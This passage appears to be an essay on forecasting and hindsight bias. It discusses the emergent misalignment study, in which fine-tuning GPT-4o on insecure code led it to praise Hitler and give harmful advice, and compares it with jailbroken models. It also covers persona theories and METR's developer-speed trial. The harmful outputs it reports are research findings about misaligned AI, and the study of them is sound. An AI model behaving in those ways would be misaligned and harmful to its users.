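Owain Evans, who supervised the project, announced the results and described a survey in which researchers rated how surprising each item on a long list of possible experimental results would be. The list mixed the team's real results with other plausible ones. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the respondents were AI safety researchers who rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

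The long list included false results as decoys, which made it harder to guess which results were real. If the team had asked only how surprising it would be for a model trained on insecure code to praise Hitler, many respondents would have guessed that it had happened, because people seldom ask such a question for no reason. Their answers would then have been subject to the distortion that Fischhoff measured when people judge known results.

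Decoys also show how each person uses the rating scale. If a respondent gives the real results 8 out of 10 for surprise and gives the decoys 8 as well, she finds everything surprising. If she gives the decoys 4, her ratings say something about the real results. (These ratings are invented.)

Decoys work only if they are about as strange and specific as the real results. If "the model praises Hitler" appears between "the model makes more spelling mistakes" and "the model writes longer answers", respondents can easily spot the odd one out. A more detailed result is also less probable, so "praises Hitler" should seem more surprising than "gives some harmful advice" even to someone who expects the model to misbehave.

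The team has not published the list, the ratings or the number of respondents, so outsiders can't check how good the decoys were. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans called it "a little survey" and said that people had not expected the result. He is probably right, but readers can't tell how many people's ratings were averaged to get "highly surprising".

Ratings of surprise are also harder to use than credences. The team could have described the training and asked respondents how likely it was that the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions would fall in each of several ranges, for example under 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 20%, and over 20%. A respondent who assigned a total of 3% to the last two ranges would have had about 5 bits of surprise at the 20% result. The answers would also have shown whether a few respondents had expected it.

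The missing details matter because the team relied on surprise to argue that its work was important. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, the team wrote that the work's main value lay in demonstrating a surprising phenomenon, and that experienced researchers had been surprised. A table of the survey's items and average ratings would have supported the claim of surprise better than the team's word.

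### Forty-eight new questions

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team selected. If researchers choose questions partly because a model has answered them strikingly, those questions will exaggerate how often the model behaves that way. The team therefore preregistered another 48 questions. They told the referees that they wanted to show the effect also appears on questions they had not used while building their datasets and training their models.

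It did appear, but much less often. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to 5.7% of the preregistered questions, by one critic's account of the published figures. If all 56 questions count equally, the overall rate is

(8 × 20% + 48 × 5.7%) / 56 ≈ 8%.

A forecast of 10% would have been too low for the selected questions and too high for the preregistered ones. One referee wanted more questions because of this drop, and noted that every other model in the manuscript had a rate of about 3% or less. The authors replied that the exact rate isn't very important, because it varies with the model and the question, and that they aimed to show that the phenomenon exists. They added that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on the preregistered questions.

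A rate of 5.7% is enough to show that the effect exists, since hardly anyone expected a coding exercise to produce any praise of Nazis. But the team also claims that emergent misalignment differs from "jailbreaking", in which training or clever prompts get a model to comply with harmful requests. The same critic put a jailbroken GPT-4o's rate on the preregistered questions at 5.2%. If that is right, the difference in how often the two models give harmful answers depends largely on the eight selected questions. The team's better argument for the distinction is that models trained on insecure code usually still refuse harmful requests that jailbroken models comply with.

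Preregistering the questions still leaves open how to score the answers. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for its fit with human values and again for coherence. The team dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted a remaining answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for values. Different cutoffs would give a different misalignment rate, so forecasters need to know them too.

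*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 follow-up, supports the claim that the effect is real. It used other narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, as training data. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these sets gave harmful answers to open-ended questions 18% to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a similar model trained on insecure code. The models trained on the new sets also gave incoherent answers less than 1% of the time, compared with 33% for the insecure-code model.

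### "Not surprising"

When the team announced its results, many people replied on social media that they had expected them. One wrote that the team had deliberately trained a model to undermine human interests in one area, so broader harm was a fairly straightforward consequence. Evans answered that researchers surveyed without knowing the results had not expected them. The critic accepted this but said he disagreed with those researchers.

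Both of them could be right, because the survey can't show what one person who didn't take part would have said. Only a dated prediction from him could show that, and he didn't offer one.

In his interview, Evans gave plausible explanations for both the result and its opposite. Neural networks can learn specific habits, so a model could learn to write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise stay the same. But a person who is kind and honest about everything except Python is an odd character, and such characters are rare in the text the model learned from. A generally malicious character is a simpler fit for the insecure-code examples. A reader who finds both arguments convincing is in the same position as the readers of Lazarsfeld's list.

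A few people reported their earlier expectations more carefully. One commentator had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. This was correct but broad enough to fit hundreds of other results, and he said the result still surprised him. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted the outcome. He thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are tied together.

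The journal's referees disagreed too. One called the spread from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another first called the observations original but of questionable significance, then wrote in the second round that "it isn't surprising that a narrow dataset can unlearn refusal", citing research from 2024 showing that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests.

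Whether the 2024 research makes the result unsurprising depends on what it would have led someone to predict. If training on insecure code had weakened the refusal direction, the model should comply when a user asks for help with a crime. It should not tell a bored user to raid the medicine cabinet, since that user made no harmful request to refuse. But the model mostly kept refusing harmful requests and gave harmful answers to innocent ones. The authors gave essentially this reply, which is a good one. The referee's stronger complaint was that the paper did not explain the mechanism and tested few kinds of training data.

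### Whether persona theories predicted it

The authors write in the supplement that, as far as they know, "no one has predicted this type of behavior before". Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted it. Supporters of simulator theory, which a writer known as Janus set out in 2022, dispute this. The theory holds that a language model learns to imitate the many kinds of people and processes that produced its training text. On this view, the helpful assistant that users talk to is one character among many, and further training can bring out others.

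One supporter claims that emergent misalignment was obvious more than a year in advance and quotes his own earlier post as proof. He argued there that a model has learned deceit, flattery and every other manipulative habit from human writing, and that training by reward will strengthen any such habit that fools the people who score its answers. He did make a real and sensible advance prediction that rewarding manipulation produces more of it, but he did not predict that training on insecure code, with no reward and no one to fool, would produce praise of Hitler.

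He admits that it is easy to fool oneself in retrospect, and that nobody guided by the theory had run the experiment, although they could have done so at least a year earlier. His own analysis also shows that the theory allows different predictions. He lists several characters who might keep slipping security holes into code, including a spy, a disgruntled employee, a security teacher's assistant and an internet troll. The spy would behave perfectly on other subjects to avoid suspicion, the teacher's assistant would have no reason to misbehave, and the troll would be offensive everywhere. To predict emergent misalignment, someone using the theory must judge beforehand how much weight the model will give to the troll.

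*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops a related view, in which a model learns many characters from text and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. The paper came out a year after the discovery and cites evidence about how training generalizes to support this view. A critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones do, so if the trained model had stayed harmless, a supporter could have said that it had taken on the character of a sloppy but well-meaning programmer. The critic said that to avoid hindsight bias, supporters would have had to state which outcome would support the theory before anyone knew the result.

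A defender replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. The defender estimated that about a sixth of them needlessly insert a command that gives every user full access to a file, so training on them could favor a malicious character over a careless one. But the defender also said that finding no emergent misalignment would not have been strong evidence against the persona view.

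That can be consistent, although it may sound contradictory. As an invented example, suppose someone gives the persona view a credence of 50% and groups all its rivals together.

| Chance of emergent misalignment if the persona view is true | Chance if it is false | Credence in the view if the effect appears | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |

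In the first row, the effect strongly supports the view, and its absence would have been only weak evidence against it. But the view gave the effect only a 30% chance, so it did not make the result obvious. In the second row, the view did make the result obvious, and finding no effect would have nearly refuted it. A supporter can hold either position, but cannot claim both that the view made the result obvious and that finding no effect would hardly have counted against it.

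The defender said that emergent misalignment was one reason they came to believe the persona view, so for them the result was accommodated rather than predicted. The result may still be good evidence, as Mercury's orbit was for Einstein's theory. But unlike Einstein's equations, the persona view depends on an estimate of how strongly a model associates insecure code with malice, and everyone now makes that estimate knowing the result.

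Forecasts about follow-up experiments are more useful for testing these theories. Soon after the release, and without having read the paper, Janus wrote that weaker models should show a weaker effect and stronger models a stronger one. The prediction about stronger models came true when GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released later, gave harmful answers far more often than GPT-4o. Janus also expected the effect in stronger models to have less to do with things that seem good or evil, which fits the GPT-4.1 result less well. He didn't give a probability for either prediction.

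A blogger reported that Anthropic's model Claude, in a discussion of the paper, gave an 85% chance of finding the effect in a base model, which has learned only to predict text. One early explanation was that the training had reversed the lessons in good behavior that companies give their models before release. A base model never had those lessons, so it should not show the effect if that explanation is right. Betley and colleagues later found the effect in a base model. The result was only 0.2 bits of surprise for Claude's forecast, but it counts heavily against the early explanation. The base model answered every question with code, so the team had to embed their questions in a programming task, and they warn that the line between insecure code and wider misbehavior is blurry there.

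### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, collected numerical forecasts for a randomized trial it reported in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI tools. Before starting, the programmers estimated how much the tools would change the time they needed. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to forecast the result.

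| Estimate | Change in time with AI | A task that takes an hour without AI would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' average forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' average forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

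The 95% confidence interval ran from about 2% more time to about 39% more, so all three average forecasts fell well outside it. The economists and the machine-learning experts made almost the same mistake despite their different training. The programmers themselves had also expected the tools to save them time. Without these forecasts, it would be easy to find the result unsurprising, because the programmers already knew their projects very well and had to spend time writing instructions and checking the tools' output.

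For anyone who keeps a prediction log, the most useful part of the trial is that the programmers still thought, after doing the work, that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had misjudged their own experience, and the error happened to agree with their prediction. This wasn't hindsight bias, because they had not yet learned the measured result. A programmer who had written "AI will make me faster: 90%" and later marked the entry from memory would have marked it true, leaving a dated and apparently successful record of a false belief. To catch the error, she would have needed a resolution criterion that compared measured times with and without AI.

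In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them unaided.

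The programmers' expectations affected which tasks they submitted. If a programmer expects AI to save her hours on a task, she has a strong reason not to submit it to a trial that may forbid her to use AI. The trial then loses the tasks where she expects the largest savings. If her expectations are even partly right, the trial will underestimate how much time AI saves. METR could reduce this problem by having programmers record a forecast for every task on their list, then comparing the tasks they submit with those they hold back.

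The original forecasts were still wrong despite the follow-up, because they were about the tools of early 2025. A log entry about AI should name the model and the date, because "AI speeds up experienced programmers" can be false one year and true the next.

### Forecasts about biological risk

In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity how language models might affect the risk of epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. When asked to assume that a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, the experts gave a median of 1.5%. Most did not expect a model to do this before 2030. Later testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

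The experts' date was badly wrong, but the second estimate may be more valuable because it makes the test harder to dismiss once a model has passed it. An expert who wrote down 1.5% for exactly this case can still decide that the test never meant much, but she has to give a reason for changing her mind.

In a randomized trial in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models are now out of date. Still, the result is some evidence that a model can answer virologists' questions well without helping a beginner much in the laboratory.
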